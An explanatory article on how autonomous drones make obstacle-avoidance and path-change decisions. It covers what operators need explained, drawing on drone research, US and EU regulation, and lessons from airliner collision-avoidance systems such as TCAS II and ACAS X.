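# Explaining a drone's path changes and obstacle avoidance to its operator

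## How a drone changes its path, and what the operator can do about it

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, has no pilot on board. Its operator, whom many rules call the remote pilot, is responsible for the flight from the ground but on many models no longer steers. Software follows a planned route, and when something is in the way, the drone brakes, turns, climbs or descends by itself to avoid it. Engineers call this an avoidance manoeuvre. The operator finds out about it while it is happening, often on a screen several kilometres from the drone.

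Explaining the manoeuvre means giving the operator the facts needed to judge it: what the sensors picked up, what the software did in response, why it did that rather than something else, and what the drone will do next. A drone that stops in mid-air may have found a crane, or a low sun in the camera may have caused the software to detect a crane that isn't there. The movement looks the same either way, but the right response is different. Work on the problem draws on robotics, research into how people supervise automated machinery, and crewed aviation, where pilots have used automatic collision warnings for decades.

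### A crane that is on no map

In a hypothetical flight, a drone is carrying medical samples at 12 m/s and a height of 60 m when its sensors detect the boom of an unmapped crane 40 m ahead. After a reaction time of 0.3 s, the drone brakes at 4 m/s² and stops about 18 m short of the boom. It then hovers for 5 s, during which the operator can reject the detour the software has already chosen. If the operator does nothing, the drone flies the detour.

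The drone cannot fly over the crane, which leaves two ways around it. The crane reaches 115 m and the drone must keep 10 m above anything it flies over, so it would have to fly at 125 m or higher, above the mission's 120 m ceiling.

| | Left detour | Right detour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance | 120 m | 260 m |
| Extra time at 12 m/s | 10 s | about 22 s |
| What lies below | people, for 8 s | a river, with nobody below |
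| Clearance from the crane | 12 m | 9 m |

The drone goes right. Its battery reserve on arrival falls from 28% to 25%, against a minimum of 20%.

To someone watching a moving dot, this choice looks odd because the route is longer and passes closer to the crane. The movement doesn't show that the left-hand route crosses people. The 9 m figure can also mislead. The 10 m margin in this example is vertical and applies to flight over an obstacle. When the drone flies beside an obstacle, the software weighs clearance against other factors. An operator who remembers "10 m" and reads "9 m" on the screen therefore has a sensible reason to reject a detour that breaks no limit.

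### From sensor to motor

Avoiding an obstacle starts with detecting it. A camera, radar or laser scanner measures distances to nearby surfaces, and software groups the measurements into objects. Other aircraft can be easier to detect because they can broadcast their position. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the main system for this, ADS-B, in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position, altitude and velocity at least once a second and a receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up the signal. Aviation rules use "detect and avoid" to mean keeping away from other aircraft, so a drone could in principle satisfy them and still be unable to detect a crane, which broadcasts no signal.

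The drone then adds its detections to a map. Many designs keep a three-dimensional model that marks each small block of space as occupied, free or unknown, and combine it with charts loaded before take-off. In the example, the charts show open air where the boom is, and the new detection overrides them.

The path planner searches this model for routes and compares them by adding up penalties for factors such as length, people below and closeness to obstacles. It usually works over seconds to minutes. At 12 m/s the drone would reach a boom 40 m away in just over three seconds, so a faster collision-avoidance layer has to act first. This software brakes or swerves when an obstacle is close, regardless of the planned route.

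*Advanced Algorithms of Collision Free Navigation and Flocking for Autonomous UAVs* (Elmokadem, 2021) presents several "reactive" methods, some flown on four-rotor drones in a university laboratory and others tested only in simulation. They need little computing power and respond quickly, but their paths are sometimes worse than those a slower search would find. One framework therefore combines reactive avoidance with a global path planner, for surroundings that are only partly mapped. Another method bends the existing path in real time around whatever the sensors detect. With a design like that, a turn can't be clearly attributed to one layer unless the designers decide beforehand where one layer stops and the next begins.

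In the last step, the flight controller turns the desired speed and direction into a tilt of the airframe and a speed for each motor, and corrects both many times a second.

In addition to the chain, designers set fail-safes in advance for when something goes wrong: the drone hovers, returns to the launch point, or lands. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) notes that most drones have some of these built in for a low battery or a malfunction. In DroneResponse, the emergency-response system used for most of the paper's examples, a low battery first raises an alert on the screen and only later starts the return. The right fail-safe can depend on the mission. Discussions with the US Navy produced a man-overboard case in which a drone that can float has found the person in the water and no other drone or rescue crew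 is near. The return function then switches off automatically, so that the drone comes down in the water when the battery dies and serves as a beacon. A human may still have reasons to override this and bring the drone home.

A drone may also hover as a fail-safe when it finds no safe way forward. On a screen, this looks identical to the 5 s hover in front of the crane, which the designers added to let the operator object. Much of what an operator sees can likewise have more than one cause, and the cause worth reporting depends on where in the system it arose.

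| What the operator sees | Where the cause lies | What a true account would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The drone brakes hard before the boom | Collision-avoidance layer | Distance to the object and closing speed |
| After the hover it turns right | Path planner | The routes compared, and what counted against each |
| It stops in clear air | Detection or map | The reading that marked empty space as occupied |
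| It sways while hovering | Flight controller | Wind, or difficulty in holding position |
| It turns back towards the launch point | Fail-safe | The condition that triggered it, such as low battery or a malfunction |

In the crane flight, the first two of these happen within a few seconds of each other. A message reading "obstacle avoided" would report them as a single event, even though the operator can sensibly dispute only the turn, because the braking is over before anyone could form an opinion about it.

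### From steering to supervising

How an operator can use such an account depends on the job. GAO found that the available technologies can detect another aircraft but that the operator must then steer the drone away by hand, although some drones have added software that carries out the manoeuvre. One company that GAO interviewed runs an operations centre where staff watch nearby aircraft through ADS-B and direct the drones away from them.

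In a second arrangement the software proposes and the operator approves each key decision, which researchers call having a human in the loop. In a third, the operator sets goals, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. Agrawal and colleagues call this a human on the loop, and it is what allows one person to look after several drones. (The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has its own scale for how much authority an AI-based system holds.)

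A drone's permission to act without asking a human can change in mid-flight. When a DroneResponse drone's camera software detects a likely victim in a river, the drone starts tracking immediately if it has permission. Otherwise, it first asks a human to confirm the sighting. An operator might withdraw the permission in weather that the vision software wasn't properly trained for.

An operator can do more than trigger an emergency stop. In Agrawal and colleagues' scheme, a supervisor can supply information the drone lacks, answer its requests, give a direct command such as "return", or widen or narrow its permissions. Feedback can also help improve the software for later missions. At the crane, an operator who knew that people had just been cleared from the ground under the left-hand route could add that fact if the interface had a place for it, but not if it offered only a "reject" button.

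In the crane flight, the operator is on the loop, and the detour goes ahead unless they veto it within five seconds. That is a short time for someone who was looking at another drone when this one stopped, because they will need some of it to find out which drone needs attention.

### The rules for flights beyond sight

The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, still generally require the operator to be able to see the aircraft. The operator must know the drone's location, altitude and direction of flight, watch the airspace for traffic and hazards, and give way to all other aircraft. Flying beyond visual line of sight requires a waiver or an exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the applicant has to show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. According to GAO, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, most of them for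 operations that rely on receiving ADS-B.

A new rule, Part 108, would replace this case-by-case system. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months from that date, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final version. On 3 December, the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final rule may differ from the proposal.

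Under the proposal, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (about 122 m, just above the ceiling in the crane example). FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes two roles at companies that hold an operating certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need a pilot certificate. Regulators often use "operator" to mean the company, so the flight coordinator is the closest match to an operator who watches the drone and can step in.

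*Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training provider Pilot Institute, says coordinators would need five hours' experience on the make and model of drone. They could monitor several drones at once, and the manufacturer's manual would set the number of drones per coordinator. They would work through what the proposal calls "simplified user interaction", which leaves little of the steering to a human. The FAA would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case.

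Those simplified controls drew some of the sharper criticism among more than 3,000 public comments. Law firm DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that industry groups and many drone companies argued that coordinators who can issue only high-level commands no longer provide the safety backstop of a skilled pilot with direct control. That seems right for a drone whose own avoidance fails at close range, but it is less clear for a case like the crane. A coordinator with no control stick can still prevent a bad detour by picking the right command from a short list in time. To do so, the coordinator must know what the drone is about to do and why, so the drone's message matters more when there are fewer controls.

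The proposal would also change right of way. Ryan explains that drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would sometimes have to yield to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Operators would therefore sometimes need an explanation when a drone does not manoeuvre. For example, a coordinator could see a drone hold its course near a crop duster and be unable to tell from the screen whether the drone has the right of way or has failed to detect the other aircraft.

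In the European Union, a commercial flight beyond the pilot's sight normally belongs to the "specific" category, which lies between the low-risk "open" category and a "certified" category closer to crewed aviation. Approval usually rests on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. According to Dronedesk (2026), a company that sells software for these assessments, the applicant estimates how many people are beneath the operation, derives a ground-risk class from that estimate and an air-risk class from the airspace, and combines the two into a level called SAIL, which determines how much assurance the authority will want.

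The crane flight would need an approval of this kind. sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization* (2026), a company announcement from July, reports a real example. It permits urban deliveries beyond the operator's sight, with medical logistics as one aim, and took nearly a year of work with the Spanish authority and the drone's manufacturer. Industry groups find such permits too slow. OKDIARIO's *Europa aspira a cinco millones de vuelos de drones diarios para 2030* describes their campaign for quicker authorisations, timed for a review of the European Commission's 2022 drone strategy.

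A SORA assessment assumes a certain number of people under the aircraft, so a detour over a crowd may take the drone outside the assumptions behind its approval, even if it clears the obstacle comfortably. The EU's drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, also requires the remote pilot to break off a flight when continuing it may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property. When the drone is out of sight, the pilot cannot do this without some account of what it is doing.

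European law is also changing who is liable for a bad manoeuvre. Mondaq's *When Commercial Drones Go To Work*, a legal commentary, notes that new product-liability rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, the manufacturer or software developer could be liable for a crash caused by an AI navigation error, even without proof of fault. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, but these start only on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. Whether a navigation function counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose and on what happens if it fails.

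### Status, alert and explanation

In all these roles, the operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Agrawal and colleagues use the standard definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding why things are as they are, and projecting what may happen next. At the crane, an operator at the first level sees that the drone has stopped in front of a boom. At the second, the operator understands that the boom caused the stop and that the ceiling rules out a climb. At the third, the operator knows that in a few seconds the drone will go right, cross the river and arrive with a 25% reserve.

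A status display mostly supports perception. It continuously shows current values (position, height, speed, battery, flight mode), which the operator has to interpret. During the hover, it would show a height of 60 m, a speed of 0 m/s and the flight mode "hold".

An alert interrupts the operator because one condition needs attention now. "Obstacle ahead, holding, 5 s to reject detour" is a useful alert, but it gives the operator no basis for deciding whether to reject the detour.

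An explanation supplies that basis. Agrawal and colleagues require it to contain the information the drone had when it made the decision, the decision itself, and a rationale that a human can follow. For the crane, it might read: "Unmapped crane ahead. Climb would break ceiling. Going right over river; left route crosses people." An operator who disagrees with the rationale can watch that drone more closely, lower its autonomy for a while, or have the software corrected after the mission.

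Agrawal and colleagues regard rationales for all decisions as critical to situation awareness. They arrived at this plausible design principle through interviews, design sessions and early field tests with firefighters and other emergency responders. But in the paper's trial, they tested a modelling method by applying it to a second mission, a building fire. They did not measure whether operators understand more when they receive rationales.

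Their drones also give explanations when a human asks. That suits an hour-long search, but with the drone in front of the crane, the operator would have only 5 s to notice the alert, ask, read the answer and decide.

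## What aviation's collision-avoidance alerts tell the pilot

Airline pilots also have about five seconds to respond. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system commands a climb, its designers assume that the pilot will start climbing within that time. Unlike the operator at the crane, the pilot doesn't have to compare routes and only has to fly the manoeuvre the system has selected.

The system is TCAS II, short for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The FAA describes it as a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. US rules require it on airliners with more than 30 seats, and European rules on those with more than 19. US airlines have flown with it since 1990, so aviation has decades of experience with how pilots react to its commands. The commands are very short and contain almost no reasons.

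### From distance to command

TCAS II finds other aircraft by sending out radio interrogations, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply. Its computer uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and direction, and most replies also contain an altitude.

The computer then estimates how much time the two aircraft have until they are closest to each other. Engineers call this time tau:

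tau = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft that are 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 3/480 of an hour left, or 22.5 s. A vertical time is calculated separately by dividing the difference in altitude by the rate at which it is shrinking. An alert normally requires both times to be short. But when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, the two can get very close while the calculated time is still long. TCAS II therefore also has fixed limits for distance and altitude difference, which trigger an alert however slowly the aircraft are closing.

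The time limits grow with altitude. Longer limits give more protection but also more unnecessary alerts.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | none |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

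The two aircraft in the example would get only a traffic advisory at 4,000 ft, but at 8,000 ft they would get a resolution advisory if their altitudes were also close or converging.

A traffic advisory prepares the pilots. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol on the display becomes an amber circle. The pilots look for the aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre on this alert alone.

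A resolution advisory is a command. The other aircraft's symbol becomes a red square, and a voice calls "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". On many vertical speed indicators, red marks show the rates of climb or descent to avoid, and a green mark shows the rate to fly.

To select the command, the computer projects the other aircraft's path and simulates both a climb and a descent. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It then selects the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. Once the aircraft are moving apart, the voice says "Clear of conflict".

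Pilots can work out part of the reason for a command from the traffic display, which shows how far above or below them the other aircraft is and whether it is climbing or descending. But the voice alert doesn't explain why they should climb rather than descend. It comes closest to an explanation with "Climb, crossing climb", which is used when the manoeuvre will take the aircraft through the other one's altitude. This manoeuvre looks the most like a mistake to a pilot, and the word "crossing" signals that it is planned.

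Even a short command can be unclear. Earlier collision-avoidance software used "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite and brought the aircraft closer together. In Version 7.1, published in 2008, the engineers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Under the old command a pilot could sometimes keep climbing at a reduced rate, whereas the new one requires level flight even when a slower climb would keep the aircraft far enough apart. The FAA expected slightly more deviations from assigned altitudes as a result. The engineers accepted a cruder manoeuvre because two words could describe it exactly. Drone designers could similarly choose a slightly worse detour if a short message can describe it.

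### ACAS X replaces the rules with a table

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, so an engineer can usually say which rule produced an alert. Its successor, the ACAS X family, works from a table that a computer calculates before any flight. The calculation covers a very large number of possible encounters, each with its own altitude difference, vertical speeds and time to closest approach. For each encounter, it gives every available advisory a score:

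expected cost of an advisory = its cost now + average cost of what may happen next

The second term assumes that the system will issue the best advisory at each later step. The designers set the penalties, making the one for a collision much larger than those for an unnecessary alert or a reversed command. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. This kind of model is called a Markov decision process.

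Airline pilots will notice little difference between TCAS II and ACAS X, because the airliner version of ACAS X keeps the familiar commands and displays. The difference matters to anyone who has to explain an advisory. The main reason for a TCAS II alert might be that the time to closest approach fell below 25 s. ACAS X advises a climb because climbing has a lower expected penalty than descending or staying level, and that penalty combines the risk of collision with the designers' wish to avoid nuisance alerts. A drone's path planner is just as hard to explain, because it also compares total penalties.

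### Staying "well clear"

TCAS II intervenes when a collision may be less than half a minute away. Pilots usually prevent such situations much earlier by looking out of the window and keeping what aviation rules call "well clear" of other aircraft. A remote pilot has no window, so detect-and-avoid standards had to define "well clear" in numbers. The main standard is DO-365, from the US standards body RTCA.

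Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, give the definition that the standard's developers accepted. An unmanned aircraft has lost well clear when these conditions are all true at once:

- The two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally.
- Their altitudes differ by less than 450 ft.
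- Their "modified tau" is less than 35 s.

Modified tau is roughly the time left until the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart:

modified tau = (distance² − 4,000²) ÷ (distance × closing speed)

With distance in feet and speed in feet per second, the earlier pair (3 nautical miles apart, closing at 480 knots) has a modified tau of about 21.4 s. If the other two conditions hold, the aircraft have already lost well clear, although at an altitude of 4,000 ft TCAS II would still issue only a traffic advisory.

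Mueller and colleagues tested a set of alerts that sound before this happens:

| Alert | Spoken words | Time before loss of well clear | What the remote pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | "Traffic, monitor" | 75 s | Watches the other aircraft |
| Corrective | "Traffic, separate" | 75 s | Agrees a manoeuvre with air traffic control, then flies it |
| Warning | "Traffic, maneuver now" | 25 s | Manoeuvres immediately, without waiting for approval |

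The preventive and corrective alerts have the same lead time but cover different situations. A preventive alert can concern an aircraft that will pass up to 700 ft above or below, outside the 450 ft limit. DO-365 uses the same three levels, with "Traffic, avoid" as the corrective wording. NASA (2023) also used that wording when testing a display for ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version. If the pilot doesn't resolve the conflict after the corrective alert, the display gives a resolution advisory, which can also be a turn ("Turn right, turn right").

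None of the three well-clear alerts includes a direction. The pilot chooses one using coloured bands on the display, which mark the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict. If the band covers everything from north to east, the pilot can turn to any other heading. NASA (2016) calls this kind of display "suggestive" because it offers a range of possible manoeuvres. It calls a display "informative" if it shows the hazard and leaves the pilot to work out what to do.

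Some newer systems recommend a specific route. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system with the bands of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. For a drone operator, a recommended route is closer to the crane detour. The operator doesn't have to choose a route but, unlike with a band, can't see what is wrong with the other directions.

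### Which display kept aircraft apart

NASA ran a series of simulator studies to find out how much guidance remote pilots need. In an early one, an advanced display produced faster responses and fewer losses of well clear than simpler displays. The display combined several tools and NASA could not tell which had helped, so it then tested them separately with nine drone pilots. Mueller and colleagues report that recommended manoeuvres and a tool for trying out a manoeuvre before flying it both significantly reduced violations.

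Mueller and colleagues studied 16 active-duty US military pilots who had flown unmanned aircraft for an average of 1,100 hours. Each pilot flew four missions, one with each display, and met six to eight other aircraft per mission. The pilots had to decide whether to manoeuvre, agree any manoeuvre with a controller and return to the flight plan when it was safe. Half of them had perfect sensor data and half had data with realistic errors.

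| Display | What it showed | Encounters in which well clear was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Position and altitude of other aircraft, plus alerts | just under 20% |
| Vector planner | The same, plus an arrow the pilot could turn to test a heading | about 10% |
| Stratway+ | Yellow bands over unsafe headings and altitudes | 6% |
| Omni Bands | Bands whose colour and pattern also showed how serious the conflict was | 4% |

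These figures count only losses for which the pilot was responsible, which excludes cases such as the other aircraft turning at the last moment. Both band displays did significantly better than information alone. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two band displays, or between either of them and the vector planner, so the evidence for guidance is stronger than the evidence for bands in particular.

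More warning time did not make up for missing guidance. When the first alert came 70 to 80 s ahead, pilots with the information-only display still lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters (25%), compared with 8 of 96 (8%) for the other three displays combined. Some pilots chose a manoeuvre that didn't create enough distance, and others avoided the aircraft but turned back towards their route too early.

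A tool can also slow a pilot's response. Slow responses led to two losses with the vector planner, more than with any other display, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that some pilots spent too long searching for a good heading. On average, pilots responded fastest with the bands, which were visible without any input.

In other simulations, with an early version of ACAS Xu, remote pilots took about 17 s on average to respond to the bands, including the time to coordinate with air traffic control. The operator at the crane doesn't have to call a controller, but 5 s still looks short for comparing options. It is closer to the time the designers of TCAS II allow for a trained response to a direct command.

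The NASA results support telling operators which alternatives are unsafe. They are weaker evidence on whether operators need the reasons in words, because no display gave any and the outcome measured was aircraft separation rather than understanding. The pilots were also choosing a manoeuvre themselves, whereas the operator at the crane has to check one the software has already chosen, which may require different information.

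### What certification rules require

For large aeroplanes, the European rule CS 25.1322 and its US counterpart, FAR 25.1322, sort cockpit alerts by how quickly the crew must react:

- A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. It is red.
- A caution requires immediate awareness and a response later. It is amber or yellow.
- An advisory requires awareness and may require a response later. It can be any colour except red or green.

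Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. By this scale, a TCAS II resolution advisory is a warning, despite its name. The rule also requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and determine the right action, if there is one. It does not require alerts to explain why one action is better than another.

The alert at the crane doesn't fit this scale well. The operator has to notice it immediately, as with a warning, but should do nothing if the detour is good. The rule sorts alerts by how urgently the crew must act, whereas a drone operator usually has to decide whether to stop something that will otherwise happen by itself. A designer could treat the alert as a caution with a visible countdown and reserve red for cases in which the drone needs help.

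CS 25.1302 covers the equipment the crew use to fly the aeroplane, including automation. The equipment's behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous where it matters for the operation, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task and see the effects of their actions. A system can meet these requirements without displaying reasons for its actions during the flight, if crews have learned how it behaves. That is harder with software whose actions depend on dozens of weighted factors, and EASA has since written separate guidance on explainability for machine learning.

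Neither rule applies to small drones, but both give designers a useful minimum because they specify what a crew must be able to do with an alert, whatever technology produced it.

### Does a trusted command need a reason?

TCAS II is the best argument for leaving reasons out of alerts. The pilot has a few seconds to respond and can't check the calculation, and the manoeuvres work best when both crews follow their commands. According to FAA safety studies, the system cuts near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even though it causes a few. If pilots had to read an explanation first, some of that benefit would probably disappear.

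The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what can happen when a crew doesn't follow a TCAS II command. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at the same altitude. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend because of crossing traffic. Seconds later, TCAS II commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS II, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

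In its guidance, the FAA tells pilots to follow a TCAS II command, called a resolution advisory, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Version 7.1 made TCAS II better at reversing its commands when two aircraft are climbing or descending together.

The accident doesn't show whether giving pilots reasons helps. The controller's instruction came with a reason and TCAS II's command didn't, yet the command was right. But the controller's reason left out something the Tupolev's crew needed to know, that the other aircraft was about to descend too. TCAS II computers exchange this information when they coordinate, but they don't pass it on to the pilots as a message. "Climb, traffic descending" would have taken about one second longer to say. Nobody can know whether it would have changed the crew's decision, but it would have explained why descending was dangerous.

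In ordinary operations, pilots often fail to follow resolution advisories correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours and found that pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly. In 58% of cases, they flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the command. IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the international associations of pilots and controllers, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

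Those numbers partly reflect strict scoring. A pilot who climbed as commanded but too slowly went into the "not followed" group, according to the presentation *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). Compliance was much better 12 s after the command, although pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes a more lenient method that credits pilots who are still changing their rate of climb or descent.

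Pilots report far fewer problems. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that pilots had not followed 15% of advisories and had responded in the opposite direction to 6%. The radar figures are the better guide to what the aircraft did, because survey answers depend on memory and honesty, and a pilot who briefly flew the wrong way may not have realised it.

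Radar can't show why pilots didn't comply. In the survey, the main reason (45%) was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. FAA guidance allows pilots to disregard an advisory if they have the right aircraft clearly in sight and can keep away from it, so some of these decisions may have been correct. Training is another factor. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise the "crossing" commands, which look the most like mistakes, only about 30% of the time. FAA guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation also mentions reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of later scrutiny.

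One finding suggests that pilots resist commands that make no sense to them. Before Version 7.0, TCAS II sometimes told a descending aircraft to climb, even though its pilots were probably about to level off anyway. The FAA found that pilots did not follow most of these commands. The engineers changed the commands rather than adding reasons to them. The new software first limited the descent, which matched what the pilots were already planning to do, and commanded something stronger only if necessary.

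The evidence shows that authority alone doesn't guarantee compliance, but it doesn't show that a spoken reason would increase it. TCAS II also relies on pilots knowing the reasons behind its commands, which they learn in advance. FAA guidance calls for classroom training on the alert thresholds and the system's limitations, as well as simulator practice. The FAA traces many operational problems to misunderstandings of how TCAS II works.

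A drone operator's job differs from an airline pilot's. TCAS II needs the pilot to carry out its command, so the main question is how to get the pilot to act quickly and correctly. A drone brakes in front of a crane on its own. Airliners are also becoming more automated, since Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory. Once software performs the maneuver, the human still has to make the decisions that follow. At the crane, the operator must decide whether to accept the right-hand detour and whether to continue the mission, and the alert "Turn right, turn right" doesn't give enough information for either decision.

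So the argument for giving commands without reasons is convincing for the collision-avoidance layer but weak for the path planner. The operator doesn't need a justification before the drone brakes. A reason is useful while the drone hovers, because the operator then has a decision to make and may have information the drone lacks.

### Small drones near cranes and wires

Most of TCAS II's technology would not help the drone avoid the crane. It detects only aircraft with working transponders, so it would miss cranes and wires. It gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 ft, and the crane flight takes place at about 200 ft. It also commands only vertical maneuvers, and a climb at the crane would exceed the mission's altitude limit.

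The distances and times don't transfer to drones either. A drone delivering samples in a city can't keep 4,000 ft away from everything. The drone detects the boom only about three seconds before a collision, whereas the shortest limit for a resolution advisory is 15 s. Triggering alerts by time rather than distance still makes sense, because 40 m gives a slow drone plenty of time to react but a fast one very little.

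False alarms are a bigger problem for drones than for TCAS II, because a transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is there, while a camera can mistake glare for a crane. The drone's operator therefore has to ask whether the obstacle exists as well as whether the detour is sensible, and TCAS II offers no model for answering the first question. In the 1960s and 1970s, the FAA and the airlines rejected earlier collision-avoidance systems partly because frequent unnecessary alarms would have made pilots stop trusting them. In the NASA study, sensor errors made alerts appear and disappear when another aircraft was 500 ft above or below, just outside the 450 ft limit, and some pilots manoeuvred unnecessarily.

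Airline pilots also have more training. They can respond to a two-word alert because they have studied and practised what the words mean. A flight coordinator under the proposed US rule could start after five hours on the drone, so a message for that person has to include more of what an airline pilot already knows.

A drone's alerts can build up from attention to action, as TCAS II and the well-clear alerts do. They can also use a small, fixed vocabulary in which each phrase has one meaning, and a message such as "Clear of conflict" to mark the end of the event. A version of "crossing" would be useful for correct manoeuvres that look wrong. At the crane, this could be a short note that the longer route is intentional.

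Bands could work too if each had a one-word label ("crane", "ceiling", "people"), which would add little to read. In the NASA displays, every band meant a conflict with another aircraft. Around the crane, directions are blocked or unattractive for different reasons: the boom is straight ahead, the ceiling rules out a climb and there are people under the left-hand route. If all three bands were red and had no labels, the operator couldn't tell that the situation on the left might have changed since take-off.

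The radio link adds a delay that airline pilots don't have. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, assume that the round trip for a message to the remote pilot and the reply can take between 0.2 and 10 s. With a 10 s delay, a rejection could not reach the drone at the crane within the 5 s window. They calculate in advance a table of how long an unmanned aircraft can safely wait for its pilot in each situation before it acts by itself. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the aircraft with the table made about 16% more use of pilot commands than one without it, and there were no near mid-air collisions. The result shows that waiting can be safe, but no human pilots took part, so the study did not test whether people would use the time well.

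Their aircraft had to calculate its waiting time because another aircraft was approaching. A crane's boom may swing, but it usually leaves much more time than an approaching aircraft does. Unlike an airliner, the drone can stop while its operator thinks, and at the crane it already has. If 5 s is too short for the operator to understand the detour, the designer can make the hover longer, as long as the battery and the airspace allow it.

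## What the explanation should contain

A longer hover gives the operator more time to read an explanation, but many manoeuvres don't need explaining. In gusty wind, a drone corrects its position many times a minute. If it explained every correction, the operator would soon stop reading the explanations and could miss an important one, such as one about a crane.

### Which manoeuvres need an explanation

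Agrawal and colleagues wrote a list of questions for designers to work through with the future users of a drone system. Four of them are about explanations:

- In which situations would humans want the drone to explain itself?
- Why does it need to do so at that point? (Its behaviour may be unexpected, for example.)
- What information should the explanation include?
- When might a human override the decision after reading the explanation, and how?

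The question about overriding is the best place to start. If an explanation could change what the operator does, the designer knows which decision it has to support. Otherwise, the drone can log the reason without displaying it.

After reading an explanation, an operator can accept the manoeuvre, reject it, take control, plan a different route, warn someone or report a fault. Each response requires different facts. The operator needs the drone's new height and heading to warn air traffic control, and needs to know what was wrong with the other routes to reject a detour sensibly. A fault report can usually wait until after landing.

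| Manoeuvre | What the operator has to decide | Explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small corrections in gusty wind | Nothing, unless the drone struggles to hold its position | No. A wind reading on the status display is enough |
| Brief braking for a bird, then back to the same route | Nothing | No. The log can keep the reason |
| Stop in front of an obstacle | Whether the obstacle is real | Yes: what the sensors detected, and where |
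| Detour that the operator can reject | Whether to accept it | Yes: why this route and not the obvious alternative |
| Climb or turn away from another aircraft | Whether to warn air traffic control or the other pilot | Yes, once the manoeuvre has begun: the drone's new height and heading, and the other aircraft's position |
| Stop in clear air | Whether to continue, take control or end the flight | Yes: the sensor reading behind the stop |
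| Return to the launch point | Whether to let it continue, and whether the landing area is free | Yes: the condition that triggered the return |
| No return, despite a low battery | Whether to order one | Yes: why the drone is staying |

The last row comes from the man-overboard case, in which the return function switches off so that the drone can serve as a beacon. Agrawal and colleagues call this a clear example of a drone that needs to explain itself, even though the drone stays where it is. An operator who sees that the battery is low and the drone isn't returning could easily conclude that the software has failed.

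Agrawal and colleagues want rationales for all decisions, so they might find this test too strict. But in their design, the software saves a rationale whenever it makes a decision, and the system can later turn that rationale into an explanation a human can read. A drone could therefore save a reason for every correction it makes for wind and display only the reasons the operator can use.

The test can also miss reasons that matter only when they recur. If glare causes one unnecessary stop, the operator has nothing to decide once the drone is moving again. After the third such stop in ten minutes, the operator might want to restrict the drone's permissions or end the flight. The software should count manoeuvres with the same cause and report the pattern.

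Agrawal and colleagues did not test the four questions about explanations in their paper. The paper's two worked examples, a drone that needs a replacement and a building fire, use other questions from the list. Starting with the operator's decision is a sensible design rule, but it still lacks experimental support.

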